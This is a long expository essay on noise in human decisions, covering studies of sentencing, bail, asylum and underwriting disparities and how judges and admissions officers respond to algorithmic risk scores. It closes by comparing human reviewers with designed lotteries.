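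*How noisy is your company*, an article in strategy+business, reports that when underwriters at one insurer priced the same case, the median difference between two of them was 55%. For claims adjusters valuing the same claim, it was 43%. These percentages are the gap between two people's answers divided by the average of the two, so 55% is roughly the difference between a premium of $8,000 and one of $14,000. The insurer's executives had expected about 10%, as did another 828 executives from various industries. Kahneman did not name the insurer, and others may do better, but the executives' guesses suggest that employees' judgments can vary widely without managers noticing.

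Audits of loan officers seem to be rare. *Noise*, a 2016 Harvard Business Review article by Kahneman and colleagues, describes an accidental one at a global financial services firm. A longtime customer sent the same application file to two offices by mistake, got very different quotes, and took the business to a competitor.

Recruiters differ considerably too. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report that when two interviewers meet the same candidates separately, their ratings correlate at only about 0.4. At that level, the interviewers agree on which of two candidates is better roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this disagreement may arise because candidates can do well in one interview and badly in the next.

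One person's judgements of the same case also vary. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, cite a study in which pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, and the correlation between their two assessments was 0.61. In another study, experts' estimates of how long a software task would take varied by 71% when they estimated it again.

In one experiment, 643 people estimated the prices of New York apartments and then reviewed their answers. Some did this by comparing pairs of apartments that they had ranked in a different order from most people. Their revised estimates were more accurate, and closer to one another, than those of people who reviewed their estimates one at a time. Advice from a model had a larger effect. The paired method works even when nobody knows the right answer, but it would also make people more consistent when the majority is wrong.

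### Judges who sentence the same offender

In 1974 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, published a study in which 50 judges sentenced the same offenders using real files. In an extortion case, one judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and another chose three years and no fine. The judges disagreed about how to treat some issues in the cases, but the researchers found that settling those disagreements would do little to reduce the disparity.

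In the best-known study, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 federal judges across the United States in 1979 and presented each with the same 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine however they liked. The main analysis, which covered 208 of the judges, measured how much of the variation in sentences came from the cases and how much from the judges.

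| Source of the variation | Prison term | Time under supervision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| The judge's general severity | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| The judge's reaction to particular facts | 23% | 25% | 46% |
| Everything else | 11% | 19% | 12% |

The length of a prison term depended about as much on the judge as on the case. The average sentence was seven years, and the judges' general severity had a standard deviation of about two and a half years. An offender could easily get nine and a half years from a judge one standard deviation harsher than average, and four and a half from a judge one standard deviation more lenient. According to the University of Chicago podcast, all the judges agreed on prison in only three of the 16 cases. In one case the average term was 8.5 years, but at least one judge chose a life sentence.

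The second and third rows of the table correspond to level noise and pattern noise, which were about equal for prison terms. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Kahneman and his co-authors say they believe pattern noise is usually the larger of the two. The study could not measure occasion noise because each judge saw each case only once.

Clancy and colleagues concluded that the differences were not random. A majority of judges agreed on the goal of the sentence in only three of the 16 cases, and judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets usually chose longer terms than those who wanted to rehabilitate him. The judges' region, political views and opinions about punishment explained about 40% of the differences in their average prison terms. Judges who considered themselves liberal gave shorter terms, and Southern judges gave longer ones. An individual judge may therefore be quite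 predictable, even though which judge an offender gets is a matter of luck.

Some of the disagreement may come from turning a judgment of seriousness into a number. Sunstein's *Noisy Law* (2025) distinguishes scales with fixed limits and verbal labels from open-ended ones, such as dollars. Two judges may agree that a fraud is "very serious" but have no shared idea of how many dollars or months that means. If so, agreeing on a few reference cases could remove much of the noise without changing any judge's view of fraud.

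### Whether invented cases exaggerate the differences

Clancy and colleagues warned that their figures were only an indication of how much the judges disagreed, not a precise measure of the disparity in real sentences. The judges had seven facts instead of a full file, and they might have agreed more with more information. A busy judge may also answer carelessly when no real person will go to prison.

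*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) removes most of these doubts. The Polish study used an examination for candidates early in their judicial careers. The 232 candidates had 390 minutes to read a court file of more than 100 pages, choose a sentence and justify it at length, and their career prospects depended on the result.

The candidates still disagreed widely. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that 54% gave one offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% chose community service, 9% sent him to prison and 5% fined him. In a theft case, some would have dropped the proceedings or imposed a fine worth six Big Macs, while others would have imposed four months in prison. Carelessness cannot explain much of this disagreement. But they were inexperienced, and working judges may learn from colleagues and appeals what the usual sentence is.

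Real rulings also show stable differences between judges. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, trained models on 18,937 French appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. Models trained on one judge's rulings predicted that judge's decisions better than a general model trained on many more rulings by other judges. The best single-judge model scored about 93 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, against 83 for the general model. But some of the difference may come from how each judge writes, because Zambrano extracted the facts from the judges' own written decisions.

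Such research is legally risky in France, which since 2019 has banned the reuse of judges' names to analyse or predict their professional behaviour, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Zambrano replaced the names with random dictionary words before linking them to the results. The ban protects judges from pressure but also makes it hard for a litigant or a court to learn that one judge is unusually harsh.

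### Asylum and bail

American immigration judges differ enormously in how often they grant asylum to people who fear persecution at home. The 2007 study *Refugee Roulette*, as cited by the educational publisher Macmillan Learning, found that one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Both judges sat in Miami, so differences between cities or nationalities don't explain the gap.

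Pairs like this still exaggerate the typical difference, because researchers have picked out the extremes. If 100 judges each decided 50 cases, and all of them would approve 40% in the long run, the most generous would probably approve about 57% and the strictest about 23% by luck alone. A range of 5% to 88% is far wider than luck would produce.

In *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices*, TRAC, a research group at Syracuse University, studied more than 370,000 federal cases from 2007 to 2011. It found that judges in the same courthouse could have very different typical sentences for similar cases. No two real cases are identical, so some of the difference may come from facts missing from the data.

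Comparisons between judges are most reliable when a court assigns cases more or less at random. Arraignment in New York City works roughly this way, because a schedule determines which judge is on duty when a defendant arrives. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this to study bail decisions. They found that the extra people jailed by strict judges came from every level of risk. If strict judges had differed from lenient ones only in drawing the line lower, those extra people would have been the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges released.

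According to Sunstein's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the strictest judges could have prevented 75.8% more crime while jailing the same number of people if they had chosen their extra detainees by predicted risk. Alternatively, they could have prevented the same amount of crime while jailing only 48.2% as many. These figures come from a simulation that assumes judges would follow the predicted ranking, which judges who see a risk score often don't.

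Random assignment is sometimes only approximate. Judges may specialise, swap shifts or keep related cases together. In 2015, Adam Chilton and Marin Levy found signs that several federal appeals courts had not formed their panels at random. Researchers usually check whether the defendants assigned to each judge have similar ages, charges and criminal records, but they can't check for differences that the court did not record.

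### How lucky and unlucky draws show what detention does

The same chance assignment of cases lets researchers measure the effects of being jailed before trial by comparing the caseloads of two judges. Comparing everyone who was detained with everyone who was released would be misleading, because judges detain people who have worse records and stronger evidence against them.

Suppose a strict judge and a lenient one each see 1,000 similar defendants.

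| | Detained before trial | Later convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 500 | 580 |
| Lenient judge | 300 | 560 |
| Difference | 200 | 20 |

The defendants were alike on average, so the 200 extra detentions are the most likely cause of the 20 extra convictions. For those 200 people, detention raised the chance of conviction by about 20 ÷ 200, or 10 percentage points. The method doesn't measure the effect of detention on defendants whom both judges would have detained.

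Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang applied this method to Philadelphia and Miami in a 2018 study. Variation in the courts' decisions gave them something close to an experiment that jailed people at random, which nobody would have allowed. They found that release before trial lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer defendants pleaded guilty. It also raised the chance of having a formal job a few years later by about 9 points.

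The calculation assumes that the strict judge detains everyone the lenient judge would detain, plus some others. Pattern noise breaks this assumption. If the strict judge is lenient about drug offences, she would release some drug offenders whom her colleague would detain, so the 200 is the number of people only she would detain minus the number only her colleague would. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) reports that judges often violate the assumption but that the resulting errors largely cancel out. The method needs only a weaker condition, that judges who would be tough on a given defendant are stricter on average than those who would not. The remaining bias was very small.

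### Hungry judges and hot days

The most famous and most disputed example of occasion noise comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a food break.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied within months that the cases did not come up in random order. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who rarely succeed, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. Andreas Glöckner pointed out in 2016 that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch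 would produce much of the same pattern even if hunger did not make the judge harsher.

The effect is also implausibly large, since a snack would have to matter more than almost anything in a prisoner's file. A similar finding was that immigration judges grant asylum less often on hot days, but in 2022 Holger Spamann corrected errors in the data and found no clear effect. Some evidence of occasion noise is more reliable, such as the pathologists' repeated readings and a finding, cited on the Macmillan page, that asylum judges are 19% less likely to approve a case after approving the previous two. But evidence for lasting differences between judges is much stronger than evidence that one judge's mood changes many results.

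### People and language models on the same files

Several recent studies have given the same legal or medical files to people and to language models. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal closely based on a real war crimes case. The researchers varied the legal precedent and the profile of the fictional defendant, who was either a remorseful man working for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who had mocked the court. His character was legally irrelevant.

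The human judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave little weight to the precedent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, followed the precedent however sympathetic the defendant was, as did law students in an earlier version of the experiment. A check with many other models largely confirmed the GPT-4o result. Posner and Saran don't conclude that the model was the better judge. A judge who bends the law to avoid an unjust result may be doing the job well, though lawyers have argued about that for centuries.

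*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that human respondents disagreed much more than models did on the same legal questions, even across different model families, settings and prompts. The models may agree because they are reliable, or only because they have learned the same tendencies from similar data.

A study of human rights cases supports the second explanation. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three models rated how comprehensive pieces of legal reasoning were. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people. Yet each model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human rating, and the researchers concluded that the models were following a shared pattern of their own. However, the average human rating is a poor standard,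 because the people agreed so little that even a flawless rater's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with it.

Making decisions more consistent can also mean adopting one profession's judgement over another's. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, gave descriptions of people with autism, ADHD and similar conditions to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models. Each had to decide whether the person needed long-term care, which in Poland can lead to benefits. The psychologists found a need for care in 5.35 of their ten cases on average and the physicians in 3.67, although the two professions rated the patients' level of functioning about equally. The models' rate was close to the physicians'.

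The interviews suggest why the assessments differed. The legal test refers to "basic life needs", which most physicians took to mean eating, washing and moving about, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. The study was small and recruited volunteers, but a patient's benefits could plausibly depend on the assessor's profession. Using a model for every case would end that variation by adopting the physicians' reading, even though nobody had decided it was correct.

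### Legitimate discretion and sentencing guidelines

Kahneman told The Conversation, in *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, that diversity of opinion is often desirable and that noise is variability "where you don't want it". He thinks courts and insurers should give consistent decisions, but film critics need not agree.

Many judges reply that variation in sentencing is sometimes desirable too. The law gives them a range because no rule can foresee every offender, and a judge who has watched a defendant testify may know things that aren't in the file. This is a good reason to treat different offenders differently, but it doesn't explain why 232 people who had read the same file differed so much, and offenders don't choose which judge's philosophy decides their sentence. Still, some of the disagreement was about the purpose of punishment, which American law had not settled in 1979, so imposing a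 single answer would have made sentences more equal without making them more just.

The United States tried to make federal judges sentence more consistently. In the 1970s a federal judge, Marvin Frankel, complained that defendants could not reliably predict whether they would get probation or years in prison. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created a commission to write guidelines, which took effect in 1987 and gave a narrow range of months for each combination of offence and criminal record. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same courthouse differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In the early years afterwards, the difference was about 11%, or 3.9 months.

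Many judges hated the guidelines, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory. The podcast reports that a harsh judge added almost three months to a sentence under the mandatory rules, and that this figure doubled after the ruling. The gap between the sentences of black and white offenders convicted of the same crime also widened. Federal Defenders (2018), who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, dispute the last point. They argue that the Sentencing Commission's analysis was flawed and that a return to mandatory guidelines would increase racial injustice.

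For more than 20 years, federal law and sentencing guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder, and most people sentenced for crack were black. A judge who thought this excessive usually had to apply the ratio anyway, so the guidelines made sentences more alike but applied one harsh rule in every courtroom. They also moved much of the discretion to prosecutors, whose choice of charge largely determined the sentencing range. Prosecutors rarely had to explain that choice in public.

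## What happens when people act on a fixed score

The federal sentencing guidelines became advisory in 2005, and most automated scores in courts, and many elsewhere, are advisory too. The model gives identical people the same score, and then a judge, loan officer or admissions officer decides what to do with it.

### One score, two reviewers

Suppose two applicants both score 640 and the lender adds no noise. It sends each file at random to one of two reviewers. One reviewer approves applicants from 630 upwards and the other from 650. The applicants get different answers when their files go to different reviewers, which happens half the time. In the opening example, where the lender applied one cut-off to noisy scores, applicants at 640 got different answers 27% of the time.

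The table shows the chance that two identical applicants get different answers when the variation comes from noise in the score, from the two reviewers, or from both. The noise again has a standard deviation of 10.

| Score before noise | Noisy score, one cut-off at 650 | Fixed score, two reviewers | Noisy score, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 0.3% | 0% | 15% |
| 640 | 27% | 50% | 50% |
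| 660 | 27% | 0% | 15% |

With two reviewers, noise does not change the chance of approval for applicants at 640. Some lose a loan that the lenient reviewer would have approved, and others get one that the strict reviewer would have refused, so each still has a 50% chance. Noise cannot increase the disagreement at 640 either. Two applicants who each have a chance p of approval get different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half and already equals one half when p is 50%. The reviewers would agree about a fixed score of 620 or 660, so noise creates new disagreement at those scores.

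The lender in this example could truthfully say that it gives identical applicants identical scores. But few reviewers apply their own cut-off as mechanically as these do. An expert may weigh the score against everything else in the file, so that random variation of a few points rarely changes the decision, whatever variation the expert adds.

### An admissions experiment with two models

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether admissions officers do this, using the experiment mentioned earlier, run in 2022 at a highly selective American university. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests during the pandemic while applications were rising, and it wanted another signal to help officers decide which files to read early or look at again. It showed them a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, giving the applicant's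 decile in the pool by a model's estimate of their chance of admission. No applicant was automatically admitted or rejected because of the score.

The researchers built two models using the same method and kinds of information, one trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. On past data, the one-year model ranked an admitted applicant above a rejected one 86.9% of the time, and the two-year model 87.8%. But the models put 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different deciles, on average two deciles apart. For each application, the officers saw one model's score, chosen at random with equal odds, and did not know which model it came from.

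A more direct test would have raised a single score for some applicants and lowered it for others. Lee and colleagues judged this impermissible because the researchers would have knowingly harmed some applicants by showing officers less favourable information than they would otherwise have seen. They used two equally defensible models instead, so no applicant got a score from a model known to be worse. They accept that an applicant whose officer saw the lower of the two scores still bore a real consequence.

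Their reasoning also counts against adding noise to a score in order to learn from it, because the university would show officers a worse estimate than the best one it has.

The experiment's main result comes from the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed.

| | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference in percentage points |
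|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.29 |
| Second model gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.56 |
| All | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.42 |

The overall difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that the choice of model swayed decisions.

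However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. About 70 more of the roughly 7,150 applicants whose lower score was shown would then have been admitted if officers had seen the higher one. The experiment rules out the possibility that officers simply follow the score, but not an effect large enough to matter to a rejected applicant.

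Lee and colleagues checked whether the low admission rate was hiding an effect of the score, since a better score can't do much for someone with almost no chance. They looked at 3,561 applicants on whom the models disagreed and whom at least one model placed in the top two deciles. About 9% of this group were admitted. They report an average effect of −0.5 percentage points, but the admission rates they list give about +0.5. The margin of error for either estimate is about two points, so this check is weaker than the main result.

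If officers relied on the score, a larger gap between the two scores should have had a larger effect. Lee and colleagues break the results down by gap, but they print the effect with the wrong sign in the rows where the first model gave the higher score, so the figures below are calculated from the admission rates in the same breakdown.

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score |
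|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 2 deciles | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 deciles | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 deciles | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| 5 deciles | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The higher score was associated with more admissions at gaps of two and three deciles, and the difference at three is hard to attribute to chance alone. At a gap of five deciles the pattern reverses, but that row contains only about a dozen admissions. Lee and colleagues consider the breakdown too erratic to show a real response. They are probably right, but officers could still have noticed some of the moderate gaps.

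Even a true effect of zero could mean either that the officers gave the score little weight, or that they took it seriously but ignored differences of a decile or two, which would be sensible given how much the models disagreed. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that it was a meaningful input. But the models were built to predict the officers' own decisions, so admission rates would have risen with the score even if nobody had looked at it.

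The experiment also did not give the same file to two officers, so it does not show whether officers agreed with one another. It shows only that most of the difference between two models did not affect their decisions. Nor does it show what they would have done if the score had come with a recommendation, as it often does in American courts.

### Virginia's sentencing score

In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. Prisons were filling up, and the state wanted to divert the quarter of these offenders with the lowest risk to probation, treatment or a shorter jail term. Probation officers or prosecutors added up points for factors such as age, sex, employment and criminal record. If the total fell below a cut-off, they ticked a box on the front sheet to recommend "alternative punishment", but judges could ignore the recommendation.

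Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just above and just below the cut-off. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. If judges had followed the recommendation every time, the difference in the chance of being locked up would have been 100 percentage points.

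Some of the variation in the score therefore affected the sentences that Virginia's judges gave. If a clerk's error or a deliberately added random amount had pushed an offender over the cut-off, his chance of incarceration would have risen by about 6 percentage points. That is small compared with the effect of an automatic rule but much larger than the 0.42 points in the admissions experiment, and an offender incarcerated as a result could spend months in prison.

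The average sentence for these offenders barely changed, because judges were more lenient to those who got the recommendation and harsher on those who did not. Sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of offenders with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the lowest fifth. Anyone looking only at the average would have concluded that judges ignored the tool.

Judges also varied widely in how far they followed it. They diverted 44% of offenders when the box was ticked and 16% when it was not. In an earlier policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the strictest judges diverted only about 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%. If two low-risk offenders went before one judge of each kind, only one of them would be diverted about 60% of the time. Some of this gap may come from differences between cases or from a lack of treatment programmes in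 some counties. But judges also held different views of the tool. In a statewide survey, only half said that they always or almost always considered the score, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience.

Some of the judges' departures from the score were systematic. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's risk score, more than the nine points for having been imprisoned five or more times. Judges tended to see youth as a reason for mercy, and they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert someone under 23 than an older offender with the same score and the same guideline sentence. Many people would call that good judgement. But judges using the same power to override the score were also about 3 percentage points less likely to divert black offenders than white offenders with similar high scores, which is much harder to defend.

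### Kentucky's bail recommendation

Kentucky has used risk scores in bail decisions since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the score and recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The formula for the score did not change. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score itself.

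Defendants who scored 13 or less got the recommendation and those who scored 14 or more did not. Albright compared how the treatment of the two groups changed after June 2011. Among defendants near the cut-off, the recommendation raised the share released without money bail by about 7.6 percentage points, from a base of 16%. Some judges had probably not looked at the scores before the law required it, so part of the increase may come from the score rather than the recommendation. In a revised version of the study, Albright (2025) allowed for this and put the effect of the recommendation alone at 30% to 40% of the earlier rate.

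The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants, but Albright suggests they changed their decisions because a recommendation let them share the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, voters may punish the judge, but a judge who followed official advice can point to it. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac something similar. Virginia also had a separate score for sex offenders, which could only lengthen the recommended sentence. Sentences for rape nevertheless fell by about 24% after the state adopted it, perhaps because judges could use a low score to justify leniency.

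In Kentucky, the recommendation raised judges' use of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. Before the reform, black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were treated similarly. Afterwards, white defendants in this group were about 10 points more likely than black defendants to be released without money bail, although all of them had the same recommendation.

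Most of this gap arose from differences between judges. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties, and those who saw more black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright let the response vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Albright suggests that the recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places, but the study can't establish this, and the pattern weakens after accounting for whether a county is rural.

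Two defendants with the same score could get different treatment because of where the police arrested them. Stevenson and Doleac found that some Kentucky judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. The median judge did so for 37%, overruling the recommended release about two-thirds of the time. The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial, with or without paying, rose from 63% to 67%, but within a couple of years it had fallen below its old level. If judges had always followed the recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points.

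### A trial in Wisconsin and wrong scores in Pittsburgh

Judges in Virginia and Kentucky changed their behaviour after a reform, but other things may have changed at the same time. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, instead ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool common in American bail hearings that adds up points for nine risk factors. Chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment before choosing between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases defendants on their promise to return to court.

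Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There was weak evidence that it led to milder decisions for women and harsher ones for men whom it rated as risky, so the average may combine opposite effects, as in Virginia. A later analysis of the same trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the assessment did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate.

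The trial compared having a score with not having one, whereas Lee and colleagues compared two scores for the same person. If a judge's decisions are no different with the assessment than without it, noise in the assessment probably doesn't affect them much. But the trial can't show how one judge's decisions would compare with another's.

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, child-welfare staff answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a tool that scores each family's risk to help them decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the tool displayed wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied those cases in 2020. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the findings, call workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

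The call workers could catch some errors because they had the caller's account and other information to compare with the score. This is the best evidence that reviewers can correct a score's errors, as institutions hope they will. A later study of the same county, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, found that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which black and white children's cases were investigated, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, discretion widened a racial gap.

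Not every reviewer catches errors. In an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. A random amount deliberately added to a score might be harder to notice than the mistakes in Allegheny. A score of 640 that should be 650 looks normal, and the reviewer would find nothing in the file to show that it was off.

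### When noise in the score reaches the decision

A simple model helps explain why these studies got such different results. Suppose a reviewer's final mark is a weighted average of the score and her own reading of the file. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 10, and different reviewers' readings of the same file have a standard deviation of 20. If the two are independent, the squares of their weighted standard deviations add, as with the parts of human decision noise.

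| Weight on the score | Variation from the score | Variation from the reviewer | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 18 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 2 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

A reviewer who gives the score a weight of 10% passes on almost none of its noise, but her decisions depend mostly on who she is. With a weight of 90% she passes on most of the noise, but the total variation is only about half as large. Lee and colleagues measured only the variation that comes from the score, shown in the second column. An institution that took their result as proof of consistent decisions would overlook the variation between reviewers, shown in the third.

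How much weight people give a score seems to depend largely on how the institution presents it. The admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters, and their score was coarse and came with no recommended action. In Virginia and Kentucky a cut-off turned the score into advice, and the advice changed decisions even in Kentucky, where the underlying score had stayed the same. Mistaken advice changes decisions too. Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl of cases in which court staff had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Some of the error carried over into the sentences that judges imposed, in what is close to a natural experiment with a noisy score.

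Reviewers add the most variation when they have different aims or face different pressures. Virginia's judges had different aims for young offenders, and Kentucky's elected judges faced different pressures from public criticism. Some reviewers may also use the score only when it suits them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study in four large American criminal courts, found that judges invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites high scores and ignores low ones is harsher than the scores alone would justify, and looks more objective than a judge who cites none.

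The timing of the draw therefore matters to an institution that wants to use chance deliberately. Suppose a lender gives everyone at 640 a 50% chance of a recommendation to approve. Reviewers follow that recommendation for 80% of white applicants and 60% of black applicants, and refuse everyone else at 640. White applicants then have a 40% chance of a loan and black applicants a 30% chance, although their chances in the draw were equal. In Karlan and Zinman's study in South Africa, loan officers likewise overrode many of the computer's random approvals. Research funders that use partial lotteries mostly avoid this problem by holding the draw after the panel has finished its work, when nobody is left to override the result.

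## Whether human variation is better than a designed lottery

Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants who score 640 to one of two reviewers, a strict one who rejects them or a lenient one who approves them. Each applicant has a 50% chance of a loan. A coin toss would give them the same chance, yet many people who accept the reviewers would object to the coin. An institution that rejects lotteries because identical people must get identical results seems to break that principle when it randomly assigns files to reviewers who would decide them differently.

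Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, argues that American courts are inconsistent about chance. They punish judges who toss coins to decide cases, but they assign cases to judges by lottery hundreds of thousands of times a year, and the outcomes of some of those cases depend on which judge gets them. To answer this charge, a defender of human review has to find a difference between a reviewer and a coin that matters to the person who loses. Four likely differences are that a reviewer can give reasons, can reconsider on appeal, bears responsibility for the decision, and is at least trying to judge correctly.

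### How a reviewer differs from a coin

A strict reviewer who refuses an applicant at 640 can truthfully tell her that late payments lowered her score. But a lenient colleague would have approved her with the same late payments, so they don't explain why she has no loan when someone with an identical file does. The strict reviewer can't explain that either, because he doesn't know what his colleague would have done. A lender that drew lots could explain it by telling her that applicants at 640 have a 50% chance of approval and that she lost the draw.

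Stated reasons are still useful. In a 2022 article, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman wrote that they help to prevent decisions based on forbidden grounds such as race, show applicants what to change, and let people correct mistakes in their records. A lottery among applicants with close scores can serve the same purposes if the lender explains the score that put each person in the draw.

Appeals reduce the effect of luck without removing it. Suppose everyone whom the strict reviewer refuses appeals, and the lender picks one of its two reviewers at random to hear each appeal. Three-quarters of applicants at 640 then get a loan, and two identical applicants get different answers 37.5% of the time instead of 50%. If appeals always went to the other reviewer, everyone who appealed would get a loan, and the strict cut-off would apply only to people who didn't know how to appeal or didn't bother.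 Appeals don't help with a lottery, because a losing draw isn't a mistake that anyone can overturn.

Some people also cannot appeal in practice. *Lucky in Your Judge* (Waldron, 2008) retells newspaper reports about small-town courts in New York State, where many judges had no legal training. A school psychologist sued a village for $1,588.60, and nobody came to court to defend it. The judge had already visited the village offices, interviewed its main witness and told its lawyer that he would throw the case out. The psychologist wanted to appeal but couldn't find a lawyer willing to cross a local judge.

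Responsibility is a real difference for a single decision, since a manager can discipline a careless or prejudiced reviewer but not a coin. It does less to justify the gap between two reviewers, because each can defend their own cut-off but neither chose the other's. The lender is responsible for the gap but may never have measured it. With a lottery, as Samaha points out, somebody must first have chosen to decide by chance, so there is always a person who can be asked to defend the odds. That person may still use the draw to avoid responsibility, much as a judge can use a risk tool's recommendation.

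Effort is the hardest of the four for a lottery to match. A reviewer who reads the file is trying to find out whether the applicant will repay. Samaha cites the legal scholar John Coons, who wrote in 1987 that random assignment of cases, unlike random decisions, preserves "the opportunity to persuade a rational arbiter". A defendant whose judge listened and disagreed had that opportunity, which he would not have had with a coin toss. It matters most in a courtroom or an interview, and little when a loan officer spends two minutes on a form.

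But effort doesn't guarantee agreement. The 232 Polish examination candidates had hours to sentence the same offender and still chose sentences ranging from a fine to prison. A lottery also doesn't have to replace effort, since research funders usually hold theirs after reviewers have read the proposals.

### The same assessment from an analyst and from a model

People may also prefer human reviewers for reasons unrelated to the reviewers' decisions. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 American online workers the same ten loan applicants. For each applicant, participants saw an estimated chance of repayment and then learned whether the person had repaid. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the estimates, and others that a statistical model had. Both sources made the same four mistakes, each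 time predicting that someone who repaid would default.

Afterwards, the participants who thought they had seen a model rated it as less accurate, less fair and harder to understand. The gap in fairness ratings was about a third of a standard deviation, so a typical participant in the model group gave a lower rating than about 63% of the analyst group. The largest gap, about half a standard deviation, was on whether participants wanted their own bank to use the analyst or the model.

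The model and the analyst got similar ratings until the first mistake, when both ratings fell, the model's by more. Mok and colleagues also varied whom the mistakes harmed. When all four harmed women, the first one lowered the model's ratings much more than the analyst's. When the mistakes harmed men and women equally, the drops did not differ significantly. By the end, participants rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model, and two people who had seen the biased analyst's work described it as fair.

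These results fit earlier experiments. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people lose confidence in a forecasting model faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people thought an algorithm was as fair as a manager at scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff.

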